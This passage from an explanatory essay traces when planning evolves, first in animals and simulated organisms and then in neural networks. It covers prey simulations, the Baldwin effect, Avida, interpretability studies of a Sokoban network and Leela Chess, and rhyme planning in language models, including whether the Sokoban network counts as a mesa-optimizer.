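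In another set, which represented land, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked their view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, which the table converts into the share of cells with obstacles.

| Clutter | Cells with obstacles | Survival of planning prey compared with habitual prey |
|---|---|---|
| Low | up to 5% | No significant difference |
| Medium | 8–15% | Significantly higher |
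| High | 19–32% | No significant difference |

Prey had nowhere to hide when there were few obstacles and few routes to choose from when there were many. A medium number of obstacles formed patches of open and closed ground, where the best route depended on what the predator did. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from its path. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the planning prey's sight to five cells or fewer, it stopped doing this and survived no more often than habitual prey with long sight.

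Mugan and MacIver also simulated prey that followed habits in cells with few connections to the rest of the grid and planned when entering or crossing well-connected areas. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned continuously.

The comparison may exaggerate the value of planning, because the habitual prey ignored the predator after setting off, whereas even *E. coli* responds to changes as it moves. A prey with a good reflex, such as turning away whenever the predator came close, might have done much better without predicting anything. However, the planning prey also gained most from imagining more future states in medium clutter, which the habitual prey's weakness can't explain.

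Mugan and MacIver then compared their grids with real habitats, using a measure of how unevenly gaps are spread. Planning beat habit in grids that resembled land, but not in grids that resembled coastal waters with small patches of seagrass or dense habitats such as coral reefs. Planning helped most in grids that resembled savanna or the Okavango Delta in Botswana. They inferred that planning became more useful when vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, because animals can see roughly a hundred times further in air than in water.

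Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning first evolved in calmer situations than encounters between predator and prey, such as an early mammal working out a path around a predator's den, and that planning against a moving opponent came later. The simulation supports the claim that planning would have been an advantage on land, but it didn't simulate evolution, so it can't show that selection would have produced a planner there. Mugan and MacIver also mention possible exceptions in the water, including groupers that hunt with moray eels.

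### What selection leaves to the individual

Skinnerian and Popperian creatures are two of the four kinds that Dennett distinguishes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by how they find good behaviour. His scheme separates what selection has to fix in advance from what it leaves to the individual.

A Darwinian creature is born with fixed responses. If they are bad, it dies, and only selection among many such creatures can improve them. *E. coli* is Darwinian because it never learns a better way of swimming, although it does try out directions. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learns by trying things, as the jumping spiders on their island did. Selection determines what it finds rewarding, and the individual learns how to get the reward.

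A Popperian creature tests possible actions in some kind of inner model and rejects the bad ones without trying them. Dennett named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Selection has to supply a way to build the model and judge the imagined results, but the creature can then choose a good action that it neither inherited nor found by trial and error. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrows tools for thinking from its culture, such as words, maps and numbers. Someone who learns the rules of a new game by reading them can plan a first move without having seen anyone play.

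Each of these abilities adds to the earlier ones without replacing them. A rat that considers two paths was still born with reflexes and still learns from rewards, so the scheme describes abilities better than it describes species.

### Reflexes, habits and drives in people

People keep all of these layers. Someone who touches a hot pan starts to pull their hand away before they feel pain, because the spinal cord, not the brain, triggers the movement. Someone who has moved house may drive to the old address out of habit, although they would give the right address if asked.

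Habits rely partly on different brain circuits from planning. As rodents practise a stable task, they move from planning to habit, and control passes to a network that includes different parts of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Mugan and MacIver note that even lampreys, jawless fish of very ancient lineage, have basal ganglia organized in much the same way, which suggests habits are extremely old. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (Thompson, Rollik and colleagues, 2026) found that mice replay a learned skill in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, without needing the hippocampus.

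Inherited rules and learning also work together in a single decision. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes mice that explored a new arena before facing any threat. When a threat came, they tended to flee to shelter by the shortest route. They had learned the layout by exploring, but didn't need to learn that a shorter escape is better.

People who plan still rely on evolved drives, because a planner needs some way to judge which predicted results are good. Hunger, fear, affection and the desire for approval all help people make that judgment. Someone may spend weeks devising a new plan for an elaborate meal, but the plan appeals to them because of an evolved liking for rich food.

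### Carrying out adaptations

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that we should think of organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and an adaptation-executer does whatever its adaptations make it do, even when circumstances have changed and this no longer helps it reproduce. A fitness-maximizer would instead work out which action would leave the most copies of its genes and take that action.

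In an essay on the same distinction, Yudkowsky remarks that someone deliberately trying to maximize their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. People like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors reproduce, but they can enjoy a cookie without thinking about reproduction.

According to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, scrub jays keep hiding food even when they don't get it back. The behavior presumably spread because the hidden food later fed the birds' ancestors, but the urge to hide food doesn't depend on that result.

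This is consistent with the evidence that people plan. The ability to plan is itself an adaptation, and people use it to pursue what their drives and experience have led them to value. One plausible reason selection produced these drives rather than a desire for fitness is that fitness is nearly impossible to observe. A child can taste within a second that fruit is sweet, but nobody can try two diets and see which one leaves more great-grandchildren. People also lacked the concept of a gene for most of history.

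The claim is also compatible with the view that organisms behave as if they were maximizing fitness. A good set of adaptations may lead to nearly the same behaviour as a calculation of fitness would, in the conditions that shaped those adaptations. The two lead to different behaviour when conditions change, as they did with contraception.

### What planning costs

Few lineages show clear signs of planning, despite its usefulness. One reason is that the work grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves but about 268 million sequences of 14 moves, the length of the shortest trip to safety in Mugan and MacIver's grid. A planner can skip most of these sequences, but it still has to do far more work than an animal that follows a habit, which needs only the next step of its routine.

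Planning takes time. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people and rodents both spend longer over difficult choices. But in water, a predator may be within striking range by the time a fish sees it, and a fish that stopped to compare escape routes would often be eaten before it had finished. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes the very fast escape reflex that fish use instead, which runs through a specialized pair of neurons called Mauthner cells.

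Planning also needs brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its energy at rest. Only part of that energy goes to planning, since the brain also handles sight, movement and the functions that keep the body alive. A large brain takes years to grow too, and during that time a child needs feeding and can't reproduce. Selection will favour the extra tissue only if better decisions later on make up for the energy used and the delay in reproducing.

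Reptiles may show that these demands matter. Many live on land and see well, so by Mugan and MacIver's argument they should benefit from planning, but there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may depend on the absolute size of the brain and on the faster neural processing of warm-blooded animals. Jumping spiders are hard to reconcile with this explanation, since they are tiny and cold-blooded. If *Portia* does compare routes before it sets off, a very small brain is enough for at least a simple form of planning.

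## Simulated evolution of reflexes and learning

Life on Earth is one run of evolution, and nobody can restart it in a different environment to see whether planners still appear. In a simulation, researchers can repeat evolution hundreds of times from the same starting point, change one feature of the environment, and record every ancestor. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) use replay experiments, which restart evolution from a saved point in its history, to study how earlier mutations make learning more likely to evolve.

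Learning is easier to test for than planning. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* gives the usual definition in biology, under which an animal has learned something if its behaviour changes because of past experience that it remembers. A planner must also predict what would happen if it acted differently.

### Twenty genes and one right answer

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains and one gene for each. Each gene had one of three forms: 1 put the connection in, 0 left it out, and ? left it open, as a switch that the organism could set during its life. Only one combination of the 20 connections benefited the organism. Organisms with open switches repeatedly tried random settings and kept them if they found the right combination. Their offspring inherited the open switches but not the settings.

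Evolution is very unlikely to solve this problem without learning. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. According to *How to Shift Bias*, the population had 1,000 members and evolved for 50 generations, so its 50,000 organisms could try at most 5 per cent of the combinations. An organism that did have the right combination would probably fail to pass it on, because its offspring would get some of their genes from a mate without it.

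Suppose an organism gets 1,000 tries in its life, and every gene it has fixed as 1 or 0 is correct.

| Genes left open | Average number of tries needed | Chance of success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |
| 0 | none | born with the right combination |

Learning gives an organism with ten right genes and ten open ones a large advantage over one with five right and fifteen open. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, organisms also scored higher the sooner they succeeded. Selection can therefore favour each additional right gene, and the once isolated peak now has a slope leading up to it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes learning as giving value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete.

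Organisms with even one wrong gene are not on the slope, because they can never succeed, however often they try. But if half the genes in the first generation are open, a quarter right, and a quarter wrong, about three organisms in a thousand will have no wrong genes, and selection can start with those.

Average fitness in the simulation reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, on a scale from 1 to 20. Without learning, it would have stayed at about 1, and Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution alone never solved the problem. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned.

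Learning also weakened selection near the end. An organism with three open genes needs only eight tries on average, so it would gain little from having them fixed, and the last few genes tended to stay open. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) reports a stronger effect in programs evolved together with a learner that started afresh in every generation. Across thirty runs on a set of logic problems, the programs' inborn accuracy never caught up with their accuracy after learning. On another problem, programs that evolved without a learner improved from a score of 0.892 to a perfect 1.000, while those that evolved with one became less able to do the task unaided.

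### Whether the haystack is realistic

Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. They conceded that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if natural selection can usually proceed through gradual improvements, as Darwin thought it did with the eye. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) points out that their problem corresponds to a structure that is useless until it is complete, and it isn't clear how many such structures there are.

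Even for this problem, learning may be unnecessary. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) shows that a large asexual population easily finds the right combination without it. Among a million organisms with random genes, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one has the right combination, and an asexual parent passes on all 20 genes together. According to the paper, Hinton and Nowlan showed how the Baldwin effect could happen, but their problem did not require it. This seems right, so the simulation is better evidence about small sexual populations than about bacteria.

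*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* makes another complaint, that the organisms used random search and didn't really learn. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that a cleverer method would strengthen their case, since most real tasks offer clues about which settings are nearly right. But a task that rewards nearly right settings might also let selection improve the organisms gradually without any learning.

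They also assumed that an organism can recognize the right combination when it finds it. They acknowledged in a footnote that this ability has to exist before learning can help. So the organism must already have some way to distinguish good results from bad ones, and the simulation provided this without requiring it to evolve.

More recent work suggests that the effect is conditional. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of learning and on how fitness varies between neighbouring designs. Kawecki reports an experiment with living fruit flies in which learning sped up genetic change in some circumstances and slowed it in others.

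### When learning is worth having

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the right answer never changed. The more common explanation of why animals learn, though, is that their environment changes. In 1991, the biologist David Stephens argued that learning should evolve where conditions differ between generations but stay fairly stable within one lifetime.

Suppose a fly must lay its eggs on either orange or pineapple, and one of them is bad for its young. A fly with an inborn preference for orange chooses well whenever orange is the better fruit. A fly that learns chooses well whenever its early experience points to the better fruit. If learning costs nothing, the more reliable guide wins:

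| How often orange is better across generations | How often early experience is right | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Inborn preference |
| 50% | 80% | Learning |
| 50% | 50% | Neither |

In the last row, conditions change so quickly within a lifetime that early experience predicts later conditions no better than a guess. Learning is then useless, so change alone is not enough to favour it.

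Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis under Stephens, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), tested this with fruit flies. The first experiment varied both how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was. After 30 generations, whether learning had evolved depended on the combination of the two. The second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable during their evolution.

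Kawecki describes a similar experiment in more detail. The experimenters first gave flies orange and pineapple, one of which contained bitter quinine. Three hours later, they gave the flies fresh orange and pineapple without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the kind of fruit that had not been bitter, and they switched the bitter fruit between generations so that an inborn preference for one fruit could not keep working. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well, and they had also become better at avoiding a smell paired with violent shaking.

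Selection improved an existing ability to learn, since unselected flies could reach similar scores with more training. The improvement also made the selected flies' larvae compete less well and shortened the adults' lives. Kawecki suggests that such drawbacks may be one reason wild flies have not evolved to learn better.

These experiments are valuable partly because they are rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report broad agreement that the predictability and timing of change matter, but they also note that direct tests are difficult and that theorists define "change" differently.

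### Reflexes and learning in Avida

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) set out to observe learning evolve where there was none. They used Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program, or digital organism, is a list of simple instructions, such as "add two values" or "move ahead". The first organisms could only reproduce. A population could hold up to 3,600 organisms, and those that did well at a task had offspring that ran faster and so reproduced sooner.

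The task was to follow a winding trail of nutrients across a grid. An organism's score was the number of new nutrient squares it visited, minus its visits to empty squares, divided by the length of the trail. Organisms that evolved the ability to sense their current square received a number from it. One fixed number marked empty squares, and another marked straight stretches of the trail. The numbers for right and left turns were picked at random for each organism. For example, 37 might mean "right" for a parent and "left" for its offspring, so organisms could learn what the turn numbers meant but could not inherit that knowledge.

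Many organisms managed without learning. Pontes and colleagues call the most successful reflexive strategy error recovery. An organism using it always turned the same way at a turn signal, say right. If that took it off the trail, it stepped back and turned left. It made the same mistake at every left turn for the rest of its life, much as some of Fabre's wasps went back into the burrow each time, but it still typically scored 78 to 84 per cent. A learner stored the signal at which it had gone wrong, turned correctly from then on, and typically scored 97 to 99 per cent.

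Pontes and colleagues ran 200 simulations of evolution, 50 in each of four environments, and examined the most common organism at the end of each run. The environments differed in how the trails began.

| Start of the trail | Runs that produced an organism able to finish | Error recovery | Learning | Mixed reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 of 50 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 of 50 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
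| First turns predictable from the number of squares before them | 23 of 50 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| First turns random | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three more runs produced learners that didn't finish the trail, so learning evolved in 14 of the 200 runs (7 per cent). All of these organisms learned the signals once and could not relearn them. In a second experiment, the two turn signals swapped meanings near the end of every trail. Out of 900 runs, 18 produced organisms that could relearn at least some swapped signals. Ten of the 18 could do so any number of times, although their ancestors had met only one swap in a lifetime.

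The most surprising result came from the environment with random first turns. It met Stephens's conditions for learning, since the signals changed between generations and stayed reliable within a lifetime, yet no organism there got past the first turn. The other environments had a predictable opening stretch, on which organisms could evolve useful reflexes before they could learn. Stephens's conditions may explain why learning is useful, but they don't guarantee that selection can produce it.

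Because the system saved every ancestor, Pontes and colleagues could trace how learning arose. They followed 21 lineages that ended in learning, and all of them evolved movement first, then sensing, then reflexive navigation and then learning. All the learners that could handle any trail had ancestors that used error recovery. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81 to 98 per cent by making the organism store the current signal after recovering from an error. The instructions for storing a signal had been present for many generations without doing anything useful.

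This also gives an answer to the question in Hinton and Nowlan's footnote. The organisms couldn't sense their own score, but they had already evolved to back away from empty squares. That reflex signalled when they had made a mistake, and they learned from the signal.

Pontes and colleagues suggest that learning was rare partly because error recovery worked so well. A learner makes fewer mistakes, but a shorter program that runs faster can still reproduce sooner. Lack of memory was not the obstacle, because relearning evolved about as often when they cut each organism's memory from 26 stored numbers to two, the minimum for the task.

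We can infer little from the 7 per cent figure about how often animals would evolve learning, because Avida organisms have no neurons and had to assemble learning from basic arithmetic and logic. *What associative learning in insects tells us about the evolution of learning* describes a growing view that any animal with a nervous system should be able to learn. On that view, it is a mistake to start models with non-learners, and researchers need to explain why some behaviour becomes fixed.

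### Growing up in a stable world

A stable start also affected brain size in a newer simulation. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, evolved neural networks that looked for food on a small grid and learned from reward which colours were edible and which were poisonous. Larger networks used more energy. For some populations, the colours changed through four seasons from the beginning, while others evolved in a single season first and experienced the other three later. Each condition had 20 runs of 1,100 generations.

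Networks shrank under changing seasons, and the populations that had started with one season mostly ended up with larger networks. These populations also found more food when each season brought new, unpredictable colours, but not when the same colours returned. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large brains may evolve in stable places and then help animals move into changeable ones.

However, even in the single-season stage, each network went through ten trials with different food colours, so an inborn taste for one colour would have failed. The colours were stable within a trial but changed between trials, which is close to the pattern that Stephens's theory says should favour learning. The result therefore counts against the idea that more change always favours bigger brains, but not against his theory.

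### Learning without planning

Even the best learners in Avida did not plan. After a wrong turn they stored a number, and when they sensed that number again they turned the other way. They never compared where each turn would lead. In Dennett's terms, selection produced Skinnerian creatures, which learn by trying things, but not Popperian ones. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also had to try out each setting, and the flies only had to avoid a smell that had once come with a bitter taste.

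A system can also plan without learning. The planning thermostat never revised the model its designers had given it, and Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey got their map and planning method from the programmers. The prey results are evidence about when planning is useful, while the Avida and fruit fly results are evidence about when learning evolves and what has to come before it. Selection did not turn a learner into a planner in any of these experiments.

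An experimenter could look for that change by testing whether organisms could combine things they had learned separately. An organism might first explore two empty paths from a junction. The experimenter would then place it directly at the far end of one path, where there was now food, and return it to the junction. An organism that only repeated turns that had led to food would have no reason to prefer either path, because neither turn had led to any. One that remembered where each path went and predicted what it would find there could choose correctly the first time.

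## Neural networks that learned to look ahead

Gradient descent, unlike the simulated evolution above, has produced networks that seem to plan. The best-studied case is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network is easier to study than a rat because researchers can change any number inside it and see what it does next.

### A network that solves box puzzles

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

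Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. It received a picture of the board and had to produce a move. The researchers did not give it the rules or a planning routine.

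The network was recurrent, meaning it kept a memory from one move to the next. Its memory was laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The most successful version had three layers and ran through them three times before each move.

After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. Another network, with a built-in routine for simulating the future, solved 84 per cent. When Guez and colleagues tested their network with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent.

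They judged planning by behaviour, and one test was whether extra time to compute helped. They made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, gained nothing from the delay, although networks of that design could solve up to 74 per cent of ordinary levels.

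The simpler design therefore probably does fairly well by using shallow rules. But the test can't rule out that the network completed a short plan before its first move. To settle that, someone would have to look for a plan inside the network and alter it.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network of the more successful type. They trained linear probes, which are very simple models, to predict two things from the network's numbers for each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

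A probe might succeed by computing the route itself, so Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board. These did much worse, which shows that the network had already computed the information, though not that it used it.

They therefore built levels with a short route, which the network took when left alone, and a long one. They edited the network's memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the arrows were only a by-product of some other process, these edits should have had little systematic effect. For comparison, they made the same edits with patterns from untrained probes. The table shows the share of levels that the network solved by the long route after the edits.

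| Layer edited | Player's route, real patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, real patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows also changed before the network moved. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it did later more accurately. During training, the arrows became readable at about the point when the network began to benefit from extra time.

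In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict over 90 per cent of box movements fifty steps ahead. They also tested edits on hard levels that weren't designed for these tests. Their probe for the player's movements scored 72 out of 100 for prediction, but editing the network with it changed the next action as intended only 7 per cent of the time. The probe for box movements scored 86, and its edits worked 49 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent when an edit only had to be able to redirect the box in at least one way that didn't obviously trap it. Both probes would have looked like good evidence of a plan if the researchers had measured only prediction.

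Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from Bush and colleagues' study, but withheld the study's results. The agents recovered 75.8 per cent of the findings on average. They did best at using probes to read information from the network and had more trouble with interventions. They missed the finding that routes grow from both ends.

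Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network often moves in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Training apparently favoured the circles because they allow more computation before a push that can't be undone.

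### How routes grow, compete and disappear

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers in the shape of the board. The paper calls 59 of them path channels, because they store future movements. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the network will push it right.

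Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds routes using what the paper calls plan extension kernels, small sets of weights that pass activity from one square to the next. Suppose a box needs six pushes to the right to reach a target. In an idealized version of the process, the network starts by marking the first push, next to the box, and the last, next to the target. One kernel then extends the route forwards from the box while another extends it backwards from the target, each adding one square per round. The two halves meet after two rounds, whereas extending the route only from the box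 would take five.

Other, weaker kernels turn a route in a new direction, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode which square a box will reach after each push.

When a route runs into a wall, the wall contributes a negative number. The same kernels then carry this negative number back along the route, so the route fades square by square until an alternative can take over at an earlier fork. To test this, the researchers changed such negative numbers to positive ones. Making this change in channels that store distant moves stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent in channels for the next few moves. In one large level, the altered network planned a route straight through a wall.

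Routes also compete directly. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one became slightly stronger and soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels involved, both routes remained.

They also looked at copies of the network saved during its two billion steps of training. The pattern of mutual suppression was absent for the first 10 million steps and fully formed by 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through. It then grew stronger but kept the same form. This dates only the competition between routes, not the whole planning process, but the earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time had appeared by 70 million steps.

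Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. Gradient descent therefore seems to reach this solution reliably, at least with this design and game.

The mechanism also explains why the network could solve long zigzag corridors on grids up to 15 by 15 but not on larger ones. The numbers in its path channels faded as routes became longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve grids up to 25 by 25 without further training.

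### Whether the network is an optimizer

The strength of activity in this network's path channels is the closest thing it has to an objective. Targets raise this activity, obstacles lower it, and routes with stronger activity beat weaker ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares this strength to a value function, which estimates how good each action would be.

The network favours whichever route connects first, which isn't quite the objective used in training. The reward penalized every step, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. Short routes normally win because they are complete sooner. The researchers tested this by giving the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.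 In ordinary play, favouring the first route to connect gives much the same result as favouring the shortest, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the difference.

The paper concludes that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. The same research group was more doubtful in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network had a plan but did not search. They had found no separate score for each plan, and the benefit of extra time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program would have to examine. The later work suggests why they found no separate score. If a route's strength helps determine whether it survives, the same numbers represent both the plan and its score.

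The network seems to have the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition requires, since it builds alternative routes, drops those that fail and keeps one that works. It is more doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective. The planning thermostat had a cost formula that someone could replace. The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, but the aim of putting boxes on them is spread through the weights that start routes at the targets and extend those routes. It is reasonable to call the network a planner, but only a borderline optimizer.

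Much about the network is still unexplained. Nobody has worked out what determines when it switches from one box to another, and moving the player by a single square sometimes changes its route for no apparent reason.

Even so, these results changed the debate. When Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2019, they were mainly concerned with what future systems might learn, and there was no accepted example of a mesa-optimizer. Guez and colleagues had described the Sokoban network five months earlier, but the only evidence that it planned was its behaviour. Researchers can now identify the numbers that store its plan and the weights that extend it. The network has only about 1.3 million weights, so learned planning doesn't require a huge network.

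### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network is a transformer, the type used in today's language models, and it picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Without the search program, it is still rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It could conceivably play this well by recognizing familiar patterns of pieces.

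To find positions where patterns might not be enough, Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They counted each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

Their main test was activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both positions and copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. This made little difference for most squares, but for the square where the piece would land on the third move, the average effect in one layer was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move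 from 50 to 13 per cent.

They also found a connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network.

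These experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they showed that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, a behavior closer to search. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

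Unlike the Sokoban network, which had no planner to copy, Leela's chess network learned from games in which an earlier network had used a search program to choose its moves. Its training therefore rewarded it for reproducing a planner's choices.

### When a shallow rule overrides the plan

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network sometimes solves a puzzle internally and then plays a different move. They worked out which move it would have chosen if the computation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

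Most of these puzzles (87.3 per cent) involved a sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece for a larger gain later. In 68.3 per cent of them, the network replaced the right move with one that neither captured a piece nor gave check. About half of the puzzles that ended in checkmate needed only two moves by the player.

To check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. They found that the future moves were still present and still affected the probability of the right move. Measurements of the late layers suggested that the errors came from a growing preference for safe positions. When they altered the network's activity to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

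A preference for safety probably helped the network during training, because most chess moves that give away a piece are bad, but it is wrong in these puzzles. So one network can contain both look-ahead and shallow rules, and finding a plan inside it doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will follow the plan. Oddly, another part of the network, which estimates each side's chances of winning, rated the position after the right move more highly in 97 per cent of these puzzles.

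### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. To write a rhyming line, it could choose the rhyme in advance and steer towards it, or improvise and find a rhyme at the end. When Anthropic gave its model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude's next line ended in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude would write without much forethought.

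Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that possible rhymes were already active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku at the break between the two lines of a couplet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present the research in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they suppressed the internal features that represented "rabbit", the model produced a different output, so those features helped determine what it wrote.

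*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test for planning, in which a representation of the final word must also influence the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that has already selected "elephant" should write "an" before it, not "a". Without this influence, the model might only be storing a rhyme until there is a place to use it.

Researchers can test whether a model has stored a rhyme by swapping its internal states between two poems. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the rhyme from places that determine it. A place counts as determining the rhyme if replacing its contents with those from a poem with a different rhyme pushes the output towards the other poem's rhyme.

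The evidence is mixed on whether models also plan the words leading up to a rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and reports that altering the internal representation of the rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less planning in the Qwen-3 models. Steering the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion weights, towards a new rhyme did change the final word. But when the researchers kept the words that the steered models had written before the rhyme and turned off the steering, the models finished the line with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

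If the models had arranged those words to suit the new rhyme, the original rhyme should have fitted less well. The 60 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because the experiment included only poems in which the models had originally rhymed successfully. But the result suggests that these models pick a rhyme early and then do little to prepare for it. A short line may not need much preparation, since many beginnings can lead to the same last word. Even a model that prepared for its rhyme would not necessarily be searching through alternative lines.

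### What depth allows and what training can find

These experiments show what particular networks learned. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved what some transformers can do in principle and what training can teach them under certain conditions. The task is to find a path through a set of points joined by one-way links. The method, depth-first search, moves to an unvisited point if there is one, goes back a step if there isn't, and continues until it reaches the target or runs out of options. The transformer writes down each point it visits, so its text records where it has been.

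With one layer, the amount of information that the layer must carry grows at least with the square of the number of points, N. With two layers, it need grow only in proportion to N log N. Further layers let the transformer check what lies beyond each link before it chooses one. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look ahead by

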